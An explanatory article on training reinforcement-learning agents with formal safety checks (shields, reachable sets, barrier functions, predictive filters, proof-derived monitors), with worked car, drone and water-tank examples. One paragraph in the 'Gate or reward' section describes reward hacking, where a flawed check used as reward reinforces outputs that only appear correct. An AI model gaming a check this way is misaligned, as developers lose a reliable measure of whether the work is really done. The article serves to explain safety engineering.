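# Training AI with a formal check on every action: methods and trade-offs

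## Reinforcement learning, safety rules and the checked action

Developers can train an AI system so that every action must pass a formal check before taking effect. A separate procedure checks the proposed action against a written rule, such as "never hit an obstacle", and a mathematical model of the surroundings. It allows the action only if it can prove that the rule will hold. The method comes from the control of machines that must not crash, such as cars, drones and robot arms. Researchers now also use formal checks to train language models, because a computer can verify a mathematical proof, a program or a command to other software.

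The underlying learning method is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Researchers have discussed its risks since the 1990s, but much less work offers firm guarantees. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) started from 620 papers on safe or verified learning and found only 47 that guarantee safety both during and after training.

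### How an agent learns

The system in training is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. For a car, the state might consist of the speed and the distance to the next obstacle, the action might be an acceleration, and the reward might measure progress along the road. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and it often assigns probabilities to actions instead of naming a single one. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that this separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning,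 where a dataset supplies the correct answers.

Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route is worth more. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it. Value and reward can differ a lot. Accelerating towards a wall may earn a good reward now but lead to a state with very low value.

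To learn which actions lead to high returns, the agent has to explore, which means trying some actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In the simplest method, called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated return.

On-policy learning algorithms need experience produced by the agent's current policy, while off-policy algorithms can use experience from any source, including old policies and human demonstrations. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and sometimes takes a random step. The on-policy algorithm SARSA learns a route that tolerates random steps, because its value estimates include them. The off-policy algorithm Q-learning estimates the value of always taking the best action, so it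 learns the optimal route, which does not tolerate random steps. The distinction matters for any training with a checker, because once something other than the policy decides which action the car executes, the experience no longer comes from the policy alone.

### Why a penalty does not keep the rule

Exploration tends to break safety rules because it makes the agent try actions it would not otherwise choose. Under ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 and ten available actions, the agent takes each action at least 1% of the time. If one of them causes a crash, the agent will crash about once in every hundred visits to that state, however much it has learned. Switching exploration off at the end of training removes the random actions, but the policy still relies on estimates. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, stresses that even an agent using its best current knowledge may choose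 an unsafe action.

Subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks a safety rule can affect its policy only after it has broken the rule during training, probably many times. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise argues that most existing penalty methods react only after a violation and give the policy no reason to stay well within the limit beforehand.

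In theory, a large enough penalty can give a safe policy *after* training. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that for a deterministic system, there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal policy both safe and as good as any safe policy can be. Any larger penalty works too. This result is less useful in practice, because training only approximates the optimal policy and the minimum penalty is often impossible to compute. Choosing an enormous penalty can also hurt learning. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) observes that heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in overly cautious behaviour that it never improves on.

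The theorem also weakens when the training objective changes. Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. The 2025 paper by Massiani and colleagues shows that with this bonus no finite penalty reproduces the rule exactly, although large enough penalties come arbitrarily close. Randomness in the environment causes a simpler problem, because the policy with the highest expected return will risk breaking the rule when the extra reward exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose that driving faster earns 2 extra units of reward but adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash, and that the penalty for a crash is 1,000. The expected penalty is 1, so the policy with the highest expected return drives faster.

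Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested small and large penalties for breaking a safety rule. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to follow a path that swings 2.5 m to either side of the lane's centre, but the safety rule allowed it only 1.8 m. They trained each method ten times and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes. With a small penalty, only 1.8% of the episodes were safe. With a large penalty, all of them were safe, but the vehicle's typical sideways error rose to 1.11 m. A policy they trained with a hard guarantee was also safe in every episode, and its typical error was 0.53 m. In a second task, where a drone flew a loop under a 3 m ceiling, 47.3% of episodes were safe with the small penalty and 99.9% with the large one.

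These tasks are a difficult test for penalties because the path deliberately leads out of the permitted region, which is also when a safety rule is needed. A large penalty can evidently produce very safe behaviour, but there is no guarantee in advance that it is large enough, and 10,000 test episodes without a crash do not rule out a crash in the next one.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard safety

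Krasowski and colleagues sort methods by the strength of their guarantees, a distinction that matters whenever a paper calls its agent "safe".

Soft constraints make safety part of what the agent optimises. They include penalties and constrained optimisation, in which the agent maximises its return while keeping the average number of violations per run below a limit. The agent can still try any action, so safety isn't guaranteed. On the lane-keeping task above, two well-known constrained methods kept to the rule in 30.0% and 64.2% of episodes. However, soft methods need no model of the environment, because the agent learns about danger from experience. This trade-off is worthwhile when mistakes do little harm.

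A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of a violation. It suits systems with parts that rarely fail, such as sensors, because it is reckless to ignore those failures, but an agent that assumed they always happen would have no safe action to take. The bound usually covers a limited number of steps, since even a tiny chance of violation at each step makes a violation almost certain over a long enough run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves safety guarantees for a training algorithm that can handle probabilistic constraints, and demonstrates it on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

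Checking every action does not always keep the overall risk below the limit. In one common design, the check accepts an action if the agent could still keep the risk below the limit afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a limit of 10% over four steps and a risky action that the agent can take once without exceeding the limit. The check accepts this action at every step because a cautious continuation still exists each time. An agent that takes it at every step exceeds the limit, even though the check never rejects an action.

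A hard guarantee means that no violation will occur, from the first step of training onwards, in any situation that the model of the environment allows. The model must therefore cover everything the real system can do that matters for safety, including measurement errors and disturbances, and the disturbances must have known bounds. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, no hard guarantee exists. Other people's behaviour is similarly hard to bound, and engineers often settle for a weaker rule under which the agent never *causes* an accident, though someone else may still drive into it. A hard guarantee also depends on the sensors. It can rule out every state that the model marks as a collision, but it cannot ensure that a camera recognises a pedestrian.

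### The checker

The simplest case with all the essential features is a car driving at 10 m/s toward an obstacle 20 m away. An action is an acceleration a between −5 m/s² (full braking) and 3 m/s², which the car holds for one second before the agent picks again. The rule is that the car must not hit the obstacle.

After one second the car has covered 10 + a/2 metres, so it is 10 − a/2 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10 + a m/s. A naive check would reject only actions that make the car hit the obstacle during that second. Even with a = 3 the car covers only 11.5 m, so this check accepts every action. But after accelerating at a = 3, the car is 8.5 m from the obstacle at 13 m/s and needs 16.9 m to stop. With the brakes fully on, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

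So a check has to look past the next state, because some states break no rule but make breaking one later unavoidable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls such states "dangerous". The work on penalties described above calls them "unviable" and uses "viability kernel" for the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever.

For the car, looking further ahead is easy. A car at speed v that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within v²/10 metres. An action is therefore safe if the distance that remains after it is at least the stopping distance at the new speed:

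10 − a/2 ≥ (10 + a)²/10

Multiplying by 10 and expanding the square gives 100 − 5a ≥ 100 + 20a + a², or a(a + 25) ≤ 0, which holds for a between −25 and 0. Since the car cannot brake harder than −5, an action passes exactly when a ≤ 0. The car may brake or hold its speed but may not accelerate, even though the obstacle is still two seconds away.

In general, a checker is a function φ of a state s and an action a:

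φ(s, a) = 1 if the procedure has verified that a is safe in s, and 0 otherwise.

The actions with φ(s, a) = 1 form the safe action set of the state s. In the car's starting state, this set is the interval from −5 to 0. Other papers use different letters for φ. *Guardian* (2025), for example, writes g and presents the function as an alternative to treating safety as a penalty or cost. Under this approach, a policy is valid only if it gives zero probability to every action outside the set.

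Krasowski and colleagues state the condition that makes the guarantee work. The checker may return 1 only if every state that could follow the action (a) obeys the rule and (b) has at least one accepted action of its own. Now suppose that the agent starts in a state that obeys the rule and has an accepted action, and that it takes only accepted actions. Then it never breaks the rule. The proof is by induction:

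- At step 0 the state obeys the rule and has an accepted action, by assumption.
- Suppose the same is true at step t. The agent takes an accepted action. By (a) and (b), whichever state follows also obeys the rule and has an accepted action. So the claim is true at step t + 1.

If the episode has a fixed end, the last state needs only to obey the rule, since no further action follows it.

The argument holds for any policy, even if the agent is untrained, badly trained or acting at random, so a guarantee of this kind can cover training as well as deployment. The argument does depend on condition (b), which the naive check omits.

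Two methods are usually used to avoid an endless search when checking condition (b), since each accepted action depends on another accepted action one step later. The designer can compute an invariant set beforehand, which is a set of states from which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. The checker then only has to confirm that the next state is in the set. Alternatively, the checker can plan a fallback manoeuvre to follow each proposed action and confirm that it ends in a harmless state, such as a standstill.

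For the car both come to the same thing. The invariant set contains every state in which the distance d is at least v²/10, and the fallback is full braking. One second of full braking from speed v leaves a distance of d − v + 2.5. Since d is at least v²/10, this is at least v²/10 − v + 2.5, which equals (v − 5)²/10, exactly the stopping distance at the new speed v − 5. So full braking always passes the check. (Below 5 m/s the car simply stops within the second, in no more than v²/10 metres.)

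Suppose the agent holds its speed, a = 0. One second later the car is 10 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the only action that now passes the same calculation is full braking, a = −5. A second after that, at 2.5 m and 5 m/s, full braking is again the only choice. The car stops with no gap between its bumper and the obstacle. The rule permits this, so a designer who wants a gap has to write a stricter rule.

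A checker is sound if it never accepts an action that breaks the rule or makes breaking it unavoidable, and permissive if it rejects few safe actions. The car's checker is both, because it accepts all the safe actions and no others. This depends on the designer having the right figure for the brakes. If the designer cautiously assumes only 4 m/s², the stopping distance becomes v²/8 and the checker accepts only actions below about −0.86. It is still sound, but it forbids the car from holding its speed, which would be safe. If the designer assumes 6 m/s², the checker accepts accelerations up to about 0.75, and every one above zero leads to a crash. The induction is still valid, but its premise about the brakes is false.

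To be sure of covering every possible outcome, real checkers usually include some next states that can't actually occur, so they reject some safe actions. Writing down the rule and computing the checker, for instance by solving a game between the agent and its environment, is a separate topic.

### Gate or reward

So far the check has acted as a gate, letting a proposed action take effect only if it passes. A formal check can also be a source of reward in training. The agent then produces its output unblocked and receives a higher reward if the result passes the check. In the car example, a gate would stop the agent from accelerating, while a reward check would let it accelerate, preferably in a simulator, and mark the run as a failure after the crash.

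A safety rule built into the reward is easy to confuse with a check on every action, because both can use the same logic. Krasowski and colleagues describe methods that write the task and its safety rule as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time, and then convert the formula into a reward. Although the rule is formal, they class this approach as a soft constraint because nothing stops the agent from breaking the rule during or after learning. A developer can also combine the two, with a check that blocks unsafe actions and lowers the reward for risky ones.

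Whether to use the check as a reward or as a gate depends mostly on how much harm a failure does. A gate makes sense for a car, because a failure means a collision. If a language model writes a faulty proof, a proof checker rejects it and the model can try again a thousand times, so the check works well as a reward and there is little need for a gate. The need is greater when the model's output is a command that deletes files or sends money.

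The effect of an error in the check also depends on whether the check is used as a gate or as a reward. An unsound gate lets through a harmful action if the agent happens to propose it. When the check is used as a reward, an error can reinforce outputs that only appear correct, so training makes them more frequent. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

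## Stating the rule and building the checker

To build a checker, a designer has to supply a rule and a model of how the environment responds to actions. For the car in the previous section, the rule was that the distance to the obstacle must never fall below zero, and the model was the physics of braking. Algorithms can turn these into a checker, but they don't test whether either is correct, so any mistake in the rule or the model carries over into the guarantee.

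### The rule

The simplest rule is a set of failure states, such as every state in which the car overlaps an obstacle. Other rules concern a sequence of states, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". Checking that rule requires knowing how long the valve has been open, which a snapshot does not show. Designers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", X means "at the next step" and F means "now or at some later step".

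Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, wrote a rule of this kind for a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear on the inlet valve, each new setting must last at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule is:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

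∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The rule requires the level to be above 0 and below 100 at every step. Whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must also be closed for the two steps after that. The last line requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for the next two steps.

Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks whatever the rule depends on during a run. For the tank, it records how recently the valve switched. The designer then combines the automaton's state with the tank's level into one larger state. Breaking the rule now means entering a failure state in this larger state space, so the algorithms below only have to deal with failure states.

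The translation works for safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because any violation is known after 30 minutes, whereas "the drone eventually reaches its target" is not, because the drone could always arrive later. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield can still help with such goals by blocking actions that make success impossible, such as draining the battery too far from the target. Guaranteeing that the drone then arrives requires further assumptions about how the agent explores.

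Some rules are too strict to enforce. No action by a car in traffic can stop another driver from ramming it, so if the model puts no limits on what other drivers do, a checker for "never collide" would reject every action. Designers therefore use the weaker rule that the agent must never cause an accident, which Krasowski and colleagues call "legal" or "passive" safety. Legal safety typically assumes that other drivers obey the traffic rules. The car must be able to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, but it need not prepare for one coming the wrong way down a motorway. Passive safety typically requires a robot to have stopped before anything hits it. Both make the problem solvable, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as the agent's fault.

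### The model

A hard guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system can do that matters for safety. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. If the model also includes behaviour that never occurs in the real system, the checker is over-cautious but still sound.

The model can also be far simpler than reality. In the tank example, the model bounds the outflow between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the inflow between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open. It leaves out the heater's energy use, although the agent's task is to save energy. Preventing an overflow doesn't require knowing how energy use depends on the water level, so the agent can learn that by trial and error.

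Engineers can test a model by comparing it with recordings of the real system and widening it until it covers all of them. This can reveal flaws in the model but can't prove that it covers everything the real system might do, since a future gust of wind may be stronger than any in the recordings. Without a conformant model, hard guarantees are unavailable. The alternatives include models learned from data, whose guarantees are usually probabilistic.

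### Finite models and a game against the wind

When the model has finitely many states, an algorithm can find every safe action in advance by treating the environment as an opponent that always responds in the worst possible way. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a drone that delivers packages in the wind, and a smaller version is easy to work through by hand.

The drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 5 from west to east and rows A to D from south to north. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C. The wind from the southwest is so strong that the drone can only fly north (N) or east (E), and on any move a gust may push it diagonally to the northeast instead. Flying north from 3A therefore leads to 3B or 4B, and flying east leads to 4A or 4B. Everything outside the grid is open air. The algorithm runs as follows:

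1. Mark the failure states, which here are the three cells of the building.
2. Look at each unmarked cell. If every action could lead to a marked cell, mark this cell too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds no new marks.
4. In each unmarked cell, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked cell.

In the first round, the algorithm marks 4A and 4B. From either cell, flying east hits the building, and flying north hits it if there is a gust. The algorithm leaves 4C unmarked because flying north from there leads to 4D or 5D, both clear of the building.

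In the second round, the algorithm marks 3A because flying east from there leads to 4A or 4B, and flying north leads to 4B if a gust comes. In the third round, nothing changes. From 2A, for example, the drone can fly north to 2B or 3B, and neither is marked. The table gives the allowed actions in each unmarked cell and the round in which the algorithm marked each of the others.

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
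|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | N, E | N, E | N, E | N, E | N, E |
| C | N, E | N, E | N, E | N | building |
| B | N, E | N, E | N | round 1 | building |
| A | N, E | N | round 2 | round 1 | building |

This table is the shield, and during training the checker only has to look up the current cell in it. The drone may not fly east from 2A, even though the building is three columns away, because two later gusts could then carry it into the wall no matter what it did. Every unmarked cell has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to an unmarked cell, so the induction from the previous section applies.

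The shield also blocks an action only if the wind could then force a crash, so no sound checker for this model could allow more actions.

This algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions, and the number of states multiplies with every new variable. A second drone on the same grid turns 20 states into 400, and a battery gauge with ten levels turns those into 4,000. Krasowski and colleagues add that the computation needed for checking also grows exponentially with the length of the temporal-logic formula. Leaving out everything irrelevant to safety helps a great deal, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states. A realistic road scene would still need many more.

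### The first shields for learning agents

In 2015 Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a reactive system, which is a system that continually responds to inputs. The shield would correct the system's outputs before they could break a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues later applied the idea to reinforcement learning by placing a shield between a learning agent and its environment.

For the water tank, their software combined the rule and the model into a game with 602 states and solved it. The resulting shield enforces two limits that do not appear in the rule. It prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none out. When the level is too low, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because the tank could lose up to 3 litres before a closed valve may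 reopen.

They tested shields in several small simulations:

- In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or standing on a bomb for more than two steps. The shielded agent learned faster than the unshielded ones. An unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the best score.
- A simulated car had to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, and with one it never crashed.
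- In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones took much less time.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. It prevented every violation but did not change the agent's performance.

In their 2018 conference version, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues replaced Seaquest with a game modelled on Pac-Man, and the shielded agent cleared it from the first episode onwards. Computing the shield took less than seven seconds for this game and no more than two for the grid, car and tank experiments.

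The shielded agents unsurprisingly kept the rules, since the simulators matched the models. Their faster learning is more informative, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because the shield supplied knowledge of the environment that the unshielded agent had to discover. Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for a model of the environment as the main drawback. They argue that it is unavoidable, since without a model one cannot know which actions are unsafe in which state.

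### Limiting the probability of failure

Treating the wind as an opponent ignores how likely a gust is. Suppose each move has a 10% chance of a gust. Flying east from 2A leads to a crash only if the drone reaches 3A and two gusts follow, and a designer might accept that risk.

A probabilistic shield calculates it. Let x_h(s) be the smallest achievable probability of failure within h steps from state s. It is 1 for failure states, and for all other states x_0(s) = 0 and

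x_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x_{h−1}(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The sum for a particular action is the risk of that action, if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield accepts the action if this risk is at most a threshold ε.

On the grid, with h = 5:

- From 4B, the best action is north, which hits the building with probability 0.1.
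- From 3A, the best action is again north. A gust takes the drone to 4B with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- Flying east from 2A leads to 3A with probability 0.9 and otherwise to 3B, which is safe. The risk is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
- Flying east from 3B leads to 4B with probability 0.9 and otherwise to 4C, which is safe. The risk is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

With ε = 0.05, the shield now lets the drone fly east from 2A but still blocks flying east from 3B. No action in 4B meets the threshold, so the designer needs a fallback, such as taking the least risky action, in case the drone ends up there. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h.

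*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment on a larger grid, with a 5% chance of a gust on each move, a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The unshielded drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a threshold of 0, it flew around the buildings instead. With the two looser thresholds, it used the gap but kept slightly further from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a threshold of 0.

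Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative threshold instead. Their shield accepts an action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 everything passes. With δ = 0.5 an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options. However, the rule places no absolute limit on danger. If the safest action has a 40% risk of failure, δ = 0.5 also permits one with an 80% risk. And if a completely safe action exists, every δ above 0 blocks all risky ones, so this shield would not let the drone fly east from 2A.

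Jansen and colleagues tested the method on Pac-Man, where the agent must collect dots while avoiding ghosts. The full game had about 10⁵⁰ states. They reduced this to about 10¹² by leaving out the dots, which do not affect whether a ghost catches the agent. They also looked only ten steps ahead and calculated the risk from each ghost separately. The largest maze still took nearly six hours on one processor core.

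In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the increase was only from 1% to 7%. In the largest, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its score. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent. Even if its probabilities are correct, a risk estimate that covers only a few steps misses dangers that arise after them.

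### Why limiting each step does not limit the whole run

The shield described in the previous section accepts a risky action at every step because a cautious continuation always remains possible, so the risk accumulates. Suppose one route carries a 5% chance of a crash per trip, all other routes are safe, and ε = 0.05. The shield accepts the route before every trip, and if the drone takes it 20 times, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

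Remembering past risks helps, but there is a deeper obstacle. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy alone. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting under uncertainty.)

Their example amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the first room meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. A shield that never interferes with either policy must permit the fatal action in both rooms, but then it also permits a policy that always fails. The shield cannot tell these policies apart because it observes only the room the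 agent enters.

A shield therefore has to assume something about what the agent would have done elsewhere. Heck and colleagues built a pessimistic version that assumes the worst, and it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk. Their optimistic version assumes the best and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weak. A third design records permitted histories as the agent runs. It limits the total risk and is more permissive than the pessimistic version, but it can need a very large record.

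Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent carry a risk budget. The run starts with a budget q equal to the permitted probability of failure. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget α(s′) to every possible next state, under two conditions:

- Σ P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q, so the average of the new budgets is no larger than the old one.
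- α(s′) is at least the lowest achievable probability of failure from s′.

A failure state has a failure probability of 1, so its budget must be 1. The average budget never rises during the run, and every run that fails ends with a budget of 1. The probability of failure therefore cannot exceed the starting budget. In the coin-toss example, the agent has to assign budgets to the two rooms before the toss. It can give 1 to one room and 0 to the other, but not 1 to both.

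This approach bounds the risk of the whole run, during and after training, and still allows policies close to the best safe one. It requires a finite model with known probabilities for everything that affects safety. The usual calculation of the lowest failure probability gives too low a value if stopped early, which would break the guarantee, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use algorithms that approach the true value from above.

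### Reachable and invariant sets

A car's speed and position can take infinitely many values, so a table of states no longer works. A checker for a continuous system can instead compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after the proposed action, under any disturbance in the model. The action passes if every state in the set obeys the rule and the agent can stay safe starting from any of them.

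If the car's real acceleration can differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s², full braking guarantees a deceleration of only 4.5 m/s², so stopping from speed v can take up to v²/9 metres. When the car is moving at 10 m/s, 20 m from the obstacle, and the agent proposes a = −1 m/s², the real acceleration is between −1.5 and −0.5 m/s². One second later the car is 10.25 to 10.75 m from the obstacle and moving at 8.5 to 9.5 m/s. In the worst case it has 10.25 m left and needs 10.03 m to stop, so the action passes. For a = 0, the car has 9.75 m left in the worst case and needs 12.25 m, so the action fails, although it passed when the model had no disturbance.

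With more variables, the exact reachable set usually has too complicated a shape to compute, so software encloses it in a simpler one. In their own experiments, Krasowski and colleagues used zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with flat sides, described by a centre c and a matrix G. They stored the set of safe states as a list of flat walls, written Cs ≤ q. The zonotope lies within the walls exactly when

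Cc + |CG|**1** ≤ q

Here Cc gives the position of the centre relative to each wall, |CG| is the matrix CG with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and **1** is a column of ones. The second term is how far the shape extends towards each wall. The check needs only a few matrix multiplications.

For most shapes, the computation needed for this kind of reachability analysis grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. The guarantee covers only the period over which the reachable sets are calculated. To extend the guarantee indefinitely, the checker confirms that the reachable set after one step lies within an invariant set computed for the same disturbances.

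Finding a large invariant set is harder. Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability solves a continuous version of the game against the wind and can handle safe sets of any shape, but it usually works on a grid over all the state variables. With 100 points per variable, four variables need 10⁸ grid points and six need 10¹². Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2018 source for a practical limit of four variables, although systems with special structure allow more. Their simulated drone has six, even though it moves only in a vertical plane. They used a more scalable method that needs no such grid, but converting its result into a list of walls would take too much computation for larger systems.

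### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(s) measures how much safety margin remains. It is zero or positive in the states where the system should stay and negative elsewhere. For a system whose rate of change is m(s) + b(s)a, the checker accepts an action a if

∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s))

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but the maximum rate falls as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin cannot shrink at all. A margin that starts at or above zero therefore never becomes negative.

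For the car, a natural margin is the distance minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/10. The distance falls at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so h changes at rate −v − va/5. With α(h) = κh, the condition becomes:

a ≤ −5 + 5κh/v

At a distance of 20 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the margin is 10 m. With κ = 1, the car may not accelerate, which happens to match the earlier check. With κ = 0.5, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. With κ = 2, every acceleration up to the car's maximum of 3 m/s² passes. When the margin is zero, only full braking passes, regardless of κ.

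The guarantee assumes that the checker constantly re-evaluates the action. It fails here with κ = 2 because the car holds each acceleration for one second, and a full second at 3 m/s² makes a crash unavoidable. A designer using a slower controller has to tighten the condition to cover the time between checks.

The inequality is linear in the action, so testing it takes almost no time even with many variables. The method requires system equations that are linear in the action, known bounds on any disturbance and, most importantly, a suitable h. Krasowski and colleagues warn that h is not easy to find, especially among moving obstacles, and that the computation needed to construct one automatically can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

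### Predictive filters

At each step, a predictive safety filter searches for a plan that starts with the proposed action, breaks no rule on the way and ends in a safe terminal set. The terminal set must be invariant, but it can be small and simple, so the filter avoids computing a large invariant set in advance. For the car, the terminal set could contain every state in which the car has stopped without hitting the obstacle.

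Suppose the car proposes a = 0 and the filter plans three steps. Holding the speed for one second and braking fully for two brings the car to rest just at the obstacle, so the filter accepts the action. If the filter planned only two steps, the car would still be moving at 5 m/s at the end of the plan, so the filter would reject a = 0 and accept only full braking. A shorter planning horizon therefore makes the filter stricter but still sound.

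If the search finds no plan, the system follows the rest of the last successful plan, which leads to the terminal set. This fallback makes the guarantee hold indefinitely, because every accepted action comes with a complete plan for reaching that set. If there are disturbances, the plan has to work for all of them, which makes the search much harder.

The number of unknowns in the search grows only in proportion to the number of variables and planned steps, but the computer must repeat the search at every step. According to Krasowski and colleagues, filters that account for disturbances are often limited to linear models when the system moves fast. Moving obstacles are also hard to handle, because a place that is safe to stop now may not be safe in ten seconds.

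### Monitors derived from proofs

The methods so far compute with numbers, but a designer can also prove a controller safe symbolically and turn the proof's conditions into a checker. Differential dynamic logic is a language for such proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The formula [α]P means that every state the system α can reach satisfies P (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019).

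Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The statement to prove has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

This means that if the train starts in a state satisfying Init, then it stays safe however often the controller makes a decision and the train moves on. The train has position x and speed v, can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

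x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The terms after x are the distance the car covers while accelerating for T seconds and the distance it then needs to stop. With the car's numbers (x = 0, v = 10, T = 1, A = 3, B = 5), the left side is 28.4 m. The obstacle is at 20 m, so the monitor rejects the acceleration, which matches the earlier calculation.

The proof uses an invariant, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means that the train can still stop in time. The proof shows that the invariant holds at the start, implies the safety rule and remains true after every decision. The same induction guarantees the car's safety, but here it covers all positive values of A, B and T at once. The guarantee has no time limit. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that such proofs are possible even when nobody can write down an exact solution to the equations of motion.

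At run time the monitor only evaluates a formula, which is fast. The proof takes the most work. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X automates many of the steps, but an expert often has to supply the invariant. More variables make the proof harder, and in the worst case the time a computer needs to settle the remaining questions about real numbers grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

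Fulton and Platzer brought this approach to reinforcement learning in 2018. They derived two monitors from each proof, which Hunt and colleagues describe in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The controller monitor checks whether the proof covers the proposed action. The model monitor checks whether the real system is behaving as the proof assumes. Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) drops the assumption of a single ideal model. The designer can supply several candidate models, and the guarantee holds as long as one of them is correct throughout.

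### When the model is wrong

Suppose the car's brakes achieve only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, while the checker assumes 5. The car is again 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the agent proposes a = 0. The checker calculates that one second later the car will have 10 m left and need 10²/10 = 10 m to stop, so the action passes. The car actually needs 10²/8 = 12.5 m. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

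A model monitor would not prevent this crash. While the car holds its speed, it moves as predicted because the brakes haven't been used. The first discrepancy appears after one second of braking, when the car is moving at 6 m/s instead of the predicted 5. By then it is 2 m from the obstacle and needs 4.5 m to stop. To prevent the crash, the monitor would have to detect the weak brakes earlier, for instance from a braking test on the same wet road before the car approached any obstacle.

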